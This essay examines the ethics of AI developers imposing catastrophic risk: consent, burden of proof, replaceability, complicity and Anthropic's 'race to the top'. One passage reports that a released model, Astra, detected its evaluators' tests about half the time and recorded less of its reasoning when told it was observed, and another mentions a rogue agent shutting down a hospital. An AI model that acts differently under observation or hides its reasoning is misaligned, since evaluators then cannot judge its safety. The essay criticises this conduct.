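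He doesn't say how small a risk has to be before people may impose it freely. In the natural rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it is hard to explain why a small chance of killing them doesn't. He also noticed that many acts that are each too safe to frighten anyone can be dangerous together. He thought banning all of them would be needlessly strict, but then somebody has to decide which are valuable enough to allow.

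### When the gamble succeeds

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) gives reason to doubt that nobody could complain if AI turned out well, as developers might claim. Thomson thinks people have claims against others not to cause them harm, but she hesitates to say they have claims against every risk. In her example, a landowner who throws a log into the highway endangers a neighbour who walks there every morning. He also very slightly endangers a man in Hong Kong who might change his plans, fly home and trip over it. Thomson would rather not say that he has infringed the rights of everyone who could conceivably have got there.

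But she thinks an act can be wrong without infringing anyone's claim. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a man called Smith acts wrongly even if the gun doesn't fire and Smith never finds out. Smith suffers no harm, but the player imposes a high risk of death on him without good reason. A developer who took a similar chance with everyone's lives would have acted wrongly even if the resulting AI cured cancer.

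This applies most clearly to high risks. A training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone is a high risk by any ordinary standard, but a researcher who adds one in a million to the chance does not impose a high risk, at least on any single person.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk and then asks when other considerations override it. He considers a risk acceptable when it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed. People in such a system exchange risks and benefits. For example, you and I may each endanger the other by driving, and both of us are better off than if neither could drive. The exchange can include different kinds of risks and benefits, so somebody who doesn't drive may still gain from ambulances and deliveries.

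Nozick discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Charles Fried, in which everyone joins a pool whose members may impose ordinary risks of death on one another. Nozick objects that a child who dies in a road accident never had the benefit of imposing such risks. Even driving is therefore not perfectly fair, but it is much closer to fair than a frontier training run.

| | Driving | Nuclear plant | Frontier training run |
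|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Several deaths | Many deaths, land unusable for decades | Everyone dies |
| Can society recover? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the people at risk impose similar risks? | Many do | No, but many use the electricity | No, but many use AI |
| Can victims or their families get compensation? | Usually | Partly | Not after extinction |
| Can people opt out? | Partly | By moving away | No |

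The risk from a nuclear plant can be partly chosen and partly imposed. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the dangers of industrial facilities, which other people tend to impose, with those of a fatty diet, which people mostly choose. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), an article in the Cato Journal, discusses when somebody has accepted a risk and when others have imposed it, using nuclear reactors as an example. A family that buys a cheap house beside a working reactor has accepted more of the risk than a family that lived there before anyone built it. A family may be able to move away from a reactor, but nobody can move out of reach of an existential catastrophe.

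People's inability to opt out matters more when the harm is irreversible and the people at risk have no say. It isn't decisive by itself, since nobody can opt out of how a national vaccination policy affects the spread of disease either.

Hansson's test also requires that the system work to each person's advantage, and AI may benefit some people at others' expense. Suppose that having AI a year sooner adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrives. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying in that year would be exposed to one percentage point of added risk in order to remove a risk of 0.07 points. The speed-up would greatly benefit a patient with a 20% chance of dying that year.

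### Principles that nobody could reject

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare individual complaints one against another and don't add them up, so a million small conveniences can't outweigh one death. This reasoning seems to count against letting AI developers impose the risk.

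The answer depends on how contractualists treat risk. Johann Frick judges complaints by each person's prospects beforehand, a view known as ex ante contractualism. Suppose a vaccine protects each of a million children from a one-in-a-thousand chance of death but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the child who receives it. The vaccine improves every child's chance of survival, so on Frick's view none has a complaint, although it will probably kill somebody. The rival ex post view judges complaints by outcomes, so the complaint of a child killed by the vaccine is not discounted for how unlikely that death was.

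Frick's view could favour speed. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes it as a rule to satisfy the strongest individual claim. In the example above, waiting a year lowers the patient's chance of survival by 19 percentage points, whereas haste lowers the 20-year-old's by less than one. The patient therefore has a much stronger claim, however many 20-year-olds there are. An ex post view might favour speed too, because some people will almost certainly die during the wait, while haste adds only a 1% chance of catastrophe.

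But both results depend on generous assumptions about AI. If AI had less than a 5% chance of curing the patient in time, even he would be safer waiting. Both also assume that a death AI fails to prevent counts the same as a death it causes, which many contractualists would dispute.

Contractualists disagree about Frick's approach for other reasons. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists would find the implications of the ex ante view very hard to accept, and recommends an ex post view. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* finds that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If the vaccine was in every child's interest beforehand, it is unclear what complaint the family of the child it killed still has. The same gap would matter for AI accidents that leave survivors, such as a rogue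 agent shutting down a hospital.

### Is it like Russian roulette?

In February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that governments which let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026).

Russell's comparison to Russian roulette is right about consent. Players normally risk their own lives, but in his version the companies point the gun at everyone. If the risk of catastrophe were 1%, the revolver would have one bullet in a hundred chambers, and few people would let a stranger fire it at them.

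Russell's comparison with Russian roulette is less apt in other respects. The odds of a revolver are known and fixed, unlike those of an AI catastrophe. Roulette also produces nothing of value. Nozick observes that mining and trains may expose a passer-by to as much danger as compulsory Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun. People forbid the game but allow trains because trains are useful. Accelerationists think AI is more useful still, so the comparison alone can't settle whether developers may impose the risk.

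They also reply that delay imposes deaths without consent, because nobody asked the people who will die before the cures arrive. Thomson's work suggests two answers. She holds that nobody has a claim to be saved, so a developer who builds more slowly doesn't wrong the sick in the way a developer wrongs people by killing them. She also thinks that saving more lives doesn't always justify injuring someone. On her view, a man may give his neighbour a minor burn to save five lives, but he may not permanently disable him.

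Neither answer fully refutes the reply. A government that bans AI development not only fails to rescue the sick but also stops others from trying. And unlike the burned neighbour, many of the people put at risk by AI might also benefit from it, which makes the case more like surgery. But doctors may operate without consent only when the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, and most adults are able to decide whether to accept the risk from AI.

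### Has the public agreed?

Developers can say that the public has already agreed to the risk through elected governments that allow their work. Legal permission makes a moral difference. Thomson thinks that if a town set aside a stretch of highway for dumping debris, a resident would do nothing wrong by throwing a log there, even if someone chose to walk along it every day. The town has weighed the danger on everyone's behalf, and residents can vote to change the rule.

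Government permission can stand in for people's consent only if the government has considered the risk. Much of what AI companies do is lawful because no legislature has decided about it, not because one has decided to accept a chance of extinction. Russell also doubts that governments reached their position freely. In Fortune (2023), he says technology companies had spent decades telling them that regulation stifles innovation.

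A government can accept a risk only on behalf of its own citizens, however carefully it decides. The Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe (1997) argued that Swedes and Danes who chose a technological risk had only themselves to blame, but people in other countries around the Baltic Sea faced an added danger they hadn't asked for. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote for a dangerous training run would leave about 96% of the people at risk without a say, and no vote today could include people not yet born.

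Opinion polls suggest that Americans might not vote that way. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. She gives no pollster, sample or question wording with the figure, so it is only a rough guide. The wording could matter a great deal, because someone worried about jobs or school essays can agree that AI is moving "too fast" without having thought about extinction. Pollsters would learn more by asking what increase in the risk of catastrophe people would accept to get better medicine a year sooner.

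The figure still makes it difficult to claim that the public has quietly consented. Using chatbots doesn't show consent either, because someone can find today's AI helpful and object to building a more dangerous successor. But even a poll that favoured developers wouldn't establish consent. If two thirds of people wanted AI to go faster, the other third would still not have agreed, and developers would have to show that the majority was entitled to decide for that third.

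### Does it matter what developers believe?

Some developers sincerely think the risk is negligible. Most people would judge them less harshly than developers who think the risk is high and go ahead anyway. According to an AFP report in Courthouse News, Russell believes the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers. If so, they can't plead ignorance, so they need a justification, such as the claim that their participation makes catastrophe less likely.

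An argument of Thomson's implies that a developer who wrongly believes an AI system is safe may be blameless and still do something impermissible. She describes a man who comes home, flips his light switch as always, and through a series of freakish coincidences badly burns his neighbour. He could not have known this would happen, so he isn't at fault, but Thomson says that he ought not to have flipped the switch and that he infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed. If she is right, other people would have good reason to stop the developer, just as they would have good reason to stop the man if they knew about the coincidences.

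*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* also recommends discounting each person's complaint by the objective risk, the chance that really exists, instead of the chance estimated from someone's limited evidence. Permissibility would then depend less on what people know, and a developer could not make a dangerous project permissible by being optimistic. But nobody knows the objective risk of a superintelligence. If hidden facts about a system already determine whether it will turn on people, that risk may be close to 0% or 100%, and a developer who can't tell which can't use it to decide beforehand.

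Blame should depend partly on how someone came to believe that a risk was small. The man with the light switch had no warning, but AI developers have had many, including public ones from their own colleagues. A developer who has studied the arguments about the risk and found them weak has a better excuse than one who avoided reading them to keep his job. Without this distinction, a company could protect itself from blame by doing no safety research, and the people who investigated the dangers most thoroughly would be the easiest to blame.

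### The burden of proof

Accelerationists can appeal to scientific practice, in which people who claim that something exists have to prove it. They also point out that no one can prove a new technology completely safe. If developers needed such proof, they could never build anything important, and the deaths that a technology would have prevented would not appear in accident statistics.

Hansson distinguishes between what scientists should accept as knowledge and what people should act on. Scientists set a high standard because false discoveries would mislead later research. But an airline that suspects a serious engine defect should delay the flight before proving the defect exists, because a needless delay is much less harmful than a crash. Similarly, under the precautionary principle as international treaties define it, people may, and often should, act against a danger that is scientifically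 plausible but unproven. The principle does not require anyone to prove that a product is harmless.

Russell also compares AI with aeroplanes. In 2023 he asked an audience whether they would board an untested plane, and added that even sandwiches were "much more regulated" than AI. He told a World Economic Forum podcast that companies should not build AI as capable as people unless they already know how to keep control of it. Engineers can test a plane with a volunteer pilot before it carries passengers, but if nobody can test superintelligence without endangering everyone, Russell's standard may amount to a ban. He would probably accept this, since the danger of testing is part of his argument.

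David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, extends the duty of caution even to AI that does what its makers intend. He argues that general intelligence may itself endanger a species, noting that horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it, while humans, after about 300,000, already threaten their own survival. This comparison is weak evidence about AI, because humans are the only case of such intelligence and the crabs' survival is little guide to how machines would behave. Anyone who wants to restrict AI needs a more specific reason to suspect danger.

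Once critics have shown that a danger is plausible, developers should bear most of the burden of proof, because they create the risk, profit from it, and know more about their systems than the people they endanger. A reasonable standard would be evidence that convinces independent judges that the risk is below a publicly agreed limit. Showing that a danger is plausible is much easier than proving that a catastrophe will happen. Demanding near-certainty from critics makes little sense, since even a small reduction in risk can justify a year's delay.

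Testing is not yet good enough to meet even this standard. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra, released in September 2026, could detect researchers' tests around half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

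## Is someone responsible if others would have done the same work anyway?

A developer who cannot show that a system is safe may argue instead that somebody else would have built it. People make this argument about every kind of speed-up, from founding a company to paying for a chatbot. It can mean that the technology is coming whatever anyone does, that another engineer would take a given engineer's place, or that her share of the work is too small to matter. Each claim needs its own answer, because one can be true while the others are false. For example, a company may be unable to replace an engineer with a rare skill, even though the field would reach the same result a month later without her.

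### Is AI coming whatever anyone does?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the boldest case that AI's course is inevitable. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

Barnett and colleagues argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, so people discover technologies in roughly a fixed order. Their main evidence is how often several people make the same discovery at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train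 GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a field rarely depends on one person. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, Gray would have had the patent. But simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence about what happens when a society decides against a technology, since nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray. Judging that requires cases in which people did try to stop a technology.

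| Technology | What happened | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep | A clone takes decades to grow up, so cheating brings no quick advantage |
| Biological weapons | A treaty banned them from 1975, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it | These weapons earned no profit, and states had others |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Regulation nearly ended it | Coal and gas could do the same job |
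| Gene splicing | Biologists paused some experiments in the 1970s, then agreed on safety rules | Fewer people were involved, with much less money at stake |
| Strong encryption | American restrictions collapsed within five years in the 1990s | Anyone could copy the software, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre |

Barnett and colleagues themselves discuss cloning, nuclear power and encryption. They conclude that people can give up a technology when it has substitutes or its benefits come slowly, but not when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. The cases fit that conclusion fairly well, although five are too few to establish a law of history.

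Even if they are right, their argument is about whether AI arrives, while the added risk depends on when it arrives. They accept that delay may be possible, and describe the real choice as whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". If new recruits can accelerate AI, its date of arrival isn't fixed. GPT-4 was trained two years after it first could have been. If each year of difference in timing changes the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, a similar gap before superintelligence would change it by two points.

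People may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that developers can bring some technologies about sooner than others. The world is safer if good defences against engineered viruses arrive before the tools to design such viruses, even if both eventually arrive.

Barnett and colleagues want AI developed quickly because they expect large benefits, including medical cures. This argument is separate from the one about inevitability. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller agrees with them that technology largely determines what a society is like, but complains that they spend only a paragraph and a half on why the result would be good.

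### When one person turns down the job

An engineer might make AI arrive sooner, unless the company would otherwise have hired someone else. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) gives the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she turned down the job, a slightly less able person would take it and save nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

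MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, causes no more pollution than her replacement would have, and gives much of her salary to charity. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another owner would have and used the money they made to save 1,200 Jews.

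An engineer at a frontier AI company can use only part of this defence. An AI catastrophe, like pollution, would harm everyone no matter who contributed to it, so she doesn't shift the danger from one group of people to another. But the company hired her because it expected her to improve its models more than the other candidates would, so she probably does more harm than her replacement would have done. If she keeps her salary, she also has no donations to offset that harm.

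In its early days, 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to found, sometimes used replaceability as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It later called that view misleadingly simple. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that someone who does half of a large harm still does a lot of harm. The employer might also have found nobody else suitable at the same salary. And the candidate who loses out goes to work somewhere else.

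Economists can say roughly how many jobs one extra worker adds to a field. Her arrival lowers wages very slightly, so companies hire a little more and some other people look elsewhere. In the simplest model of supply and demand,

jobs added = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

where e_d measures how strongly companies' hiring responds to wages, and e_s how strongly workers respond. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, uses the same ratio to work out who gains when someone joins a labour market. If the two responses are equally strong, she adds half a job. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains that the answer is close to zero where a licensing body fixes the number of places, and close to one where an employer needs such unusual skills that it can't fill its posts.

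Kuhn thinks many companies in software and finance hire everyone who is good enough. If so, each recruit adds a whole job. A commenter on his post replied that such companies raise their standards as more good people apply, so each recruit adds less than a whole job. Another commenter, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, suggested 0.2 to 0.8 jobs per recruit for ordinary job markets. None of these figures comes from measurements of AI research.

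The people she displaces can displace others in turn. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this the iteration effect. Suppose three frontier companies have one vacancy each, and there are four candidates. Our researcher is the best of them and brings AI forward by 53 minutes a year. The others would bring it forward by 50, 45 and 40 minutes (all invented figures).

| Vacancy | If she refuses | If she accepts | Extra speed-up |
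|---|---|---|---|
| First company | Second-best candidate, 50 minutes | Researcher, 53 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Second company | Third-best candidate, 45 minutes | Second-best candidate, 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Third company | Fourth-best candidate, 40 minutes | Third-best candidate, 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hospital software | Researcher | Fourth-best candidate | None |

If she compares herself only with the person who would otherwise have had her job, she concludes that she brings AI forward by three minutes. Over the whole chain of replacements, she brings it forward by 13 minutes, which is her 53 minutes minus the 40 that the candidate who leaves the frontier would have contributed. If one of the companies created an extra job for that candidate, she would bring AI forward by the full 53 minutes.

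If there is an even chance that her job is an extra post, she brings AI forward by 33 minutes on average, about 60% of her full contribution. If each year of speedup adds one percentage point of risk, that comes to about 5,100 expected deaths. Comparing her only with the person who would otherwise have had her job would give about 460, and ignoring replacement altogether would give 8,200.

The researcher's decision indirectly adds to safety work if the last candidate in the chain goes into alignment research, but it takes safety work away if she gave up an alignment job herself. She can learn something about the first link by asking the company what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours recommends. Her pay is also a clue, since someone who won a large salary by convincing her employer that she would be hard to replace can't easily tell others that she is replaceable.

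### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

In 1973, the English philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which a replacement really is waiting and would do even more harm. George, a chemist in poor health with small children to support, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal.

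Anyone who counts only results will tell George to take the job, since his family gets an income and the weapons arrive later. Williams objected that George has built his life around certain convictions, and that he is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't responsible for what the other man does. *Utilitarianism and Integrity*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, summarises the complaint as saying that utilitarians hold people responsible for too much, including what others do.

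80,000 Hours gives a simpler example. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, most people agree that it is still wrong to shoot the victim first, even though the victim would die either way.

Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs results. In his other example, soldiers will kill 20 prisoners unless Jim shoots one of them, in which case the other 19 will be spared. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. So an engineer who could prevent a great deal of harm by taking a job might still have to take it.

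MacAskill mainly replies that integrity gives people a reason to refuse only if they have a relevant conviction. Many young people have no deep objection to the industry they join. He argues that others may have misunderstood what their convictions require. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm, but he used his earnings to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

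His reply shows that Williams's argument is limited as a test of responsibility. On that argument, an engineer who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to refuse frontier work that a colleague who has never thought about it lacks, though both add the same risk. A chief executive with the same fear has even more reason to hesitate than George, because he decides what the company builds and can't describe it as someone else's project. A fearful investor can't usually claim to need the money as George does, since he can invest elsewhere. A worried customer can easily cancel a subscription, but keeping it also compromises her less, because using a product conflicts less with her convictions than building it would.

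### Contributions too small to notice

The philosopher Jonathan Glover observes in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that most people wouldn't take "someone else will do it" very seriously as an excuse, but that it is hard to refute if only consequences matter. He treats it as one of several arguments that a single act is insignificant.

His best-known example involves a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole meal again, but no bandit has taken enough from anyone for that person to notice. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

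Glover answers with what he calls the principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes a hundredth of a meal from each of a hundred people has therefore done as much harm as one who takes a whole meal from one person.

On this principle, even a customer's share may not be negligible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's revenue of $24 billion a year lets it add one percentage point of risk, or 82 million expected deaths. A customer who pays $240 a year supplies one part in a hundred million of that revenue, so her share is 0.82 of an expected death. An investor who supplied a hundredth of the company's money would have a share of 820,000. Each person's share of the joint result can be larger than the risk that person adds. If the customer cancelled, the company might borrow the $240, and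 if the investor withdrew from a popular funding round, another would probably take his place. An engineer's share likewise stays the same even if someone else would have taken the job. The chief executive's share is harder to calculate, because his decisions direct what everyone else contributes.

Glover meant the principle for harms that come in degrees, such as hunger, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Kagan (2011) considers cases in which the results are bad if enough people act, yet no single person seems to make a difference. In one example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average. A company might similarly approve a new data centre once it has a certain number of subscribers, and no subscriber knows whether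 her payment will trigger the approval. People who call their contribution too small to matter often overlook a small chance of a large effect.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that a person might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, but that a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Reactors have many components, and if their designers accepted that chance for every component every day, a disaster would soon follow. A researcher who adds one in a million to the chance that everyone dies is in much the same position as the engineer, and thousands of colleagues are taking similar chances.

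Parfit also argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. This applies to the earlier example of six companies whose systems share a fatal flaw, where no company adds any risk by itself but together they cause the disaster.

Parfit decided who belongs to such a set by looking for the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. A few chief executives could together stop frontier development, but so could a few thousand engineers, the largest investors, or many millions of customers. If "smallest" means the fewest people, engineers and customers are not responsible, but if it means a group without unnecessary members, all of them could be. The second reading seems better, because under the first, engineers would stop being responsible merely because their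 employers had gained the power to halt the work without them.

### Taking part and being in charge

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argues that people can be responsible for a harm even if their own actions made no difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000) he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been missing. Kutz holds each airman accountable for what the crews did together, because each meant to do his part in the raid.

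An engineer at a frontier company clearly takes part in this sense, even if the company could quickly replace her. If she knows about the danger, she is helping to impose a risk on other people, even though she is also helping to build useful AI and nobody there intends a catastrophe. Whether that makes her complicit in a wrong depends on whether it is permissible for the company to impose the risk.

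A chief executive takes part more fully, since he sets the common aim and recruits others to it. A venture capitalist who funds a new model shares that aim, but a teacher whose pension fund owns shares in the company hardly does. Customers buy a service without joining the project. They are more like motorists, who jointly pollute the air without a common plan. Kutz finds such unorganised groups harder to deal with than air crews. His account works better for deciding who took part than for deciding how much blame each person deserves, because a cleaner at an AI company may intend to help as sincerely as its chief scientist.

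The political theorist Dennis Thompson was more concerned with telling such people apart. In 1980 he described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible. He criticised two common responses. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top ignores how much subordinates decide for themselves, and that blaming the organisation as a whole lets individuals hide. He preferred to ask what each person contributed, what they knew or should have known, and how free they were to act differently. He didn't accept "someone else would have done it" as a general excuse.

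By these standards, the engineer is responsible for her own work and for failing to give warnings she could have given, though less so if her managers hid the test results from her. The chief executive can't plead ignorance if he built a company in which bad news doesn't reach him. An investor with a seat on the board can question a schedule or vote against it, unlike someone who owns a few shares. Most customers know little about a company's safety work and can influence it only by buying from someone else.

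### Does sharing responsibility reduce it?

A person's blame for a wrong does not shrink because more people took part in it, though people often assume it does. If two people push a boulder onto a man, each has committed murder. Robert Nozick made this point by denying that responsibility is like a bucket that holds less after someone has taken some out. A thousand engineers who knowingly did something seriously wrong together could therefore each deserve serious blame.

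Shares of compensation must add up to a fixed total, because the victims need paying only once and a court has to divide the bill. The risks that individual parties add need not sum to the total risk. For the six companies with a shared flaw, they sum to zero. If two safeguards prevent a disaster only when both work, and two people each neglect one, each person may add no risk given what the other did, even though the disaster is certain to get through. The sum can also exceed the total risk. If a project needs both a chip supplier and a research team, and neither can be replaced, each adds the project's entire risk.

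People also tend to divide responsibility when it suits them. According to a post about MacAskill's proposal on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, someone can feel wholly responsible for the good she does but only partly responsible for the harm. The same happens in AI when developers take credit for future cures but say that a dangerous model would have appeared without them. As in the researcher's case, if others would have done the same work anyway, the developers' contribution to the benefit shrinks as much as their contribution to the harm.

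People's duties do depend on their power. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimate, a chief executive who postpones a training run by six weeks changes the date of dangerous AI by 50 to 80 times as much as our researcher does in a year, unless rivals fill the gap. He therefore has a much stronger duty to find out whether the run is safe. But power alone doesn't make him more blameworthy, since he may use it well. An engineer who falsifies a safety test may deserve more blame than an executive she deceives.

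### Whom do experts hold responsible?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Each expert rated responsibility only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

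The experts scored seven kinds of organisation or person from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to address the risk, and causal influence over it. They counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median score and at least 90% were within one point of it.

Developers of general-purpose AI had median scores of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, with a consensus on most of them. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI scored only 2 to 3, though the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

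The ratings are less clear for companies that supply data or computing power. Saeri and colleagues call these companies' responsibility comparatively low in one place and moderate to high in another. They say more data wouldn't settle disagreement about such companies, because it is largely a moral disagreement about how much weight to give distant causes.

One of the 24 risks was competition that leads developers or states to rush out unsafe systems. The experts put the chance that this would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if organisations took no further precautions, and at about 7% if they took practical and affordable ones. "Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less than an existential catastrophe. The experts may also be more worried than most of their peers, since some volunteered and everyone rated risks in their own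 specialism.

The study supports the view that responsibility should grow with power, but partly because its definition of responsibility already included ability and influence. It has no category for investors or individual employees, so a high score for developers doesn't show how to divide that responsibility between a chief executive and an engineer. The score also concerns who should address the risks, not who deserves blame after a disaster.

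Saeri and colleagues see some value in spreading responsibility widely, because one organisation's safeguards may catch what another's miss. But they warn that when many people share responsibility, nobody may end up taking it. They recommend that developers and governments keep the main responsibility and that everyone else's precautions serve as additional protection.

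## Can people who fear AI make it safer by helping to build it?

Many people at frontier companies help to build AI even though they think it could cause a catastrophe. Some say that others would do the same work if they didn't. Others claim that their work makes a catastrophe less likely. This second claim is harder to defend, because the work has to reduce the risk in other ways by more than it adds by speeding up AI.

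Suppose a careful company brings dangerous AI forward by three months. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, the company adds 0.25 points and has to remove at least that much through its research or its influence on others. If the total risk is 20%, it needs to cut that risk by about an eightieth. If each year adds five points, it needs to cut the risk by about a sixteenth. Neither cut is obviously out of reach, so the claim that such a company can make AI safer is worth taking seriously.

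### The race to the top

Amodei calls his version of the claim the "race to the top." A company at the frontier develops and publishes safety methods, which its rivals can then adopt. Responsible practices also attract good staff, so rivals copy the practices to compete for the same people. He stresses that he doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei has seen the recruiting part work. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of a particular practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. He says once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest.

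Engineers do tend to move to Anthropic from its rivals. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives figures that the investment firm SignalFire published in May 2025. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for it. But SignalFire attributed some of this to Anthropic being the fashionable new company. Google DeepMind also kept 78% of its recruits for two years, close to Anthropic's 80%. The figures therefore don't show that engineers choose Anthropic because of safety.

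Better evidence comes from the practices that rivals have copied. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. Within a year OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024) credits Anthropic's policy with some influence on both. When Amodei announced Anthropic's commitment to having independent evaluators inside the company, Altman promised the same day to match it. However, rivals can copy a document without making equally demanding promises, and they will copy the easiest practices first.

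Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races. Its competition to build superintelligence makes others hurry, while the example it sets makes them more careful. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, the industry gains little when everyone meets those standards but still faces the full effect of the extra speed.

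Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks it has less influence that way. A company needs models good enough to attract staff and customers, but it doesn't need to release the best model first. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for having a careful company near the frontier than for having one that advances it.

### Safety-minded founders and their competitors

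Before Anthropic, the founders of other companies had also hoped to make AI safer. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on safety. They started DeepMind in 2010. In 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's staff later decided that it wasn't safe enough either, and left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk had warned about existential risk for about a decade before he founded xAI.

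Each company founded to correct the last one became another competitor. Mallaby thinks the founders are an exaggerated version of everyone else, excited and frightened by technology but willing to accept its risks. This may explain their behaviour, but it doesn't justify imposing the risk on people who haven't accepted it.

A founder's sincerity is weak evidence that a new AI company will reduce the risk, as the history of these companies shows. Suppose ten groups of researchers honestly estimate whether starting a company would reduce the risk, when in fact any of the ten companies would slightly increase it. Some groups will be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Only the optimists will start companies, so the founders will all be sincere but wrong. The history doesn't prove that founding these companies was a mistake, since without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI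 and sped up its work instead.

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research widely, but in 2023 it withheld most details of how it had trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety. That year it also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, then dissolved the team less than a year later. Secrecy may sometimes be safer, since open publication also helps careless developers, but it is harder to see how closing the alignment team reduced the risk.

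Anthropic has faced similar criticism. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026. In a farewell message that appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he described constant pressure, inside the company and in himself, "to set aside what matters most." Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

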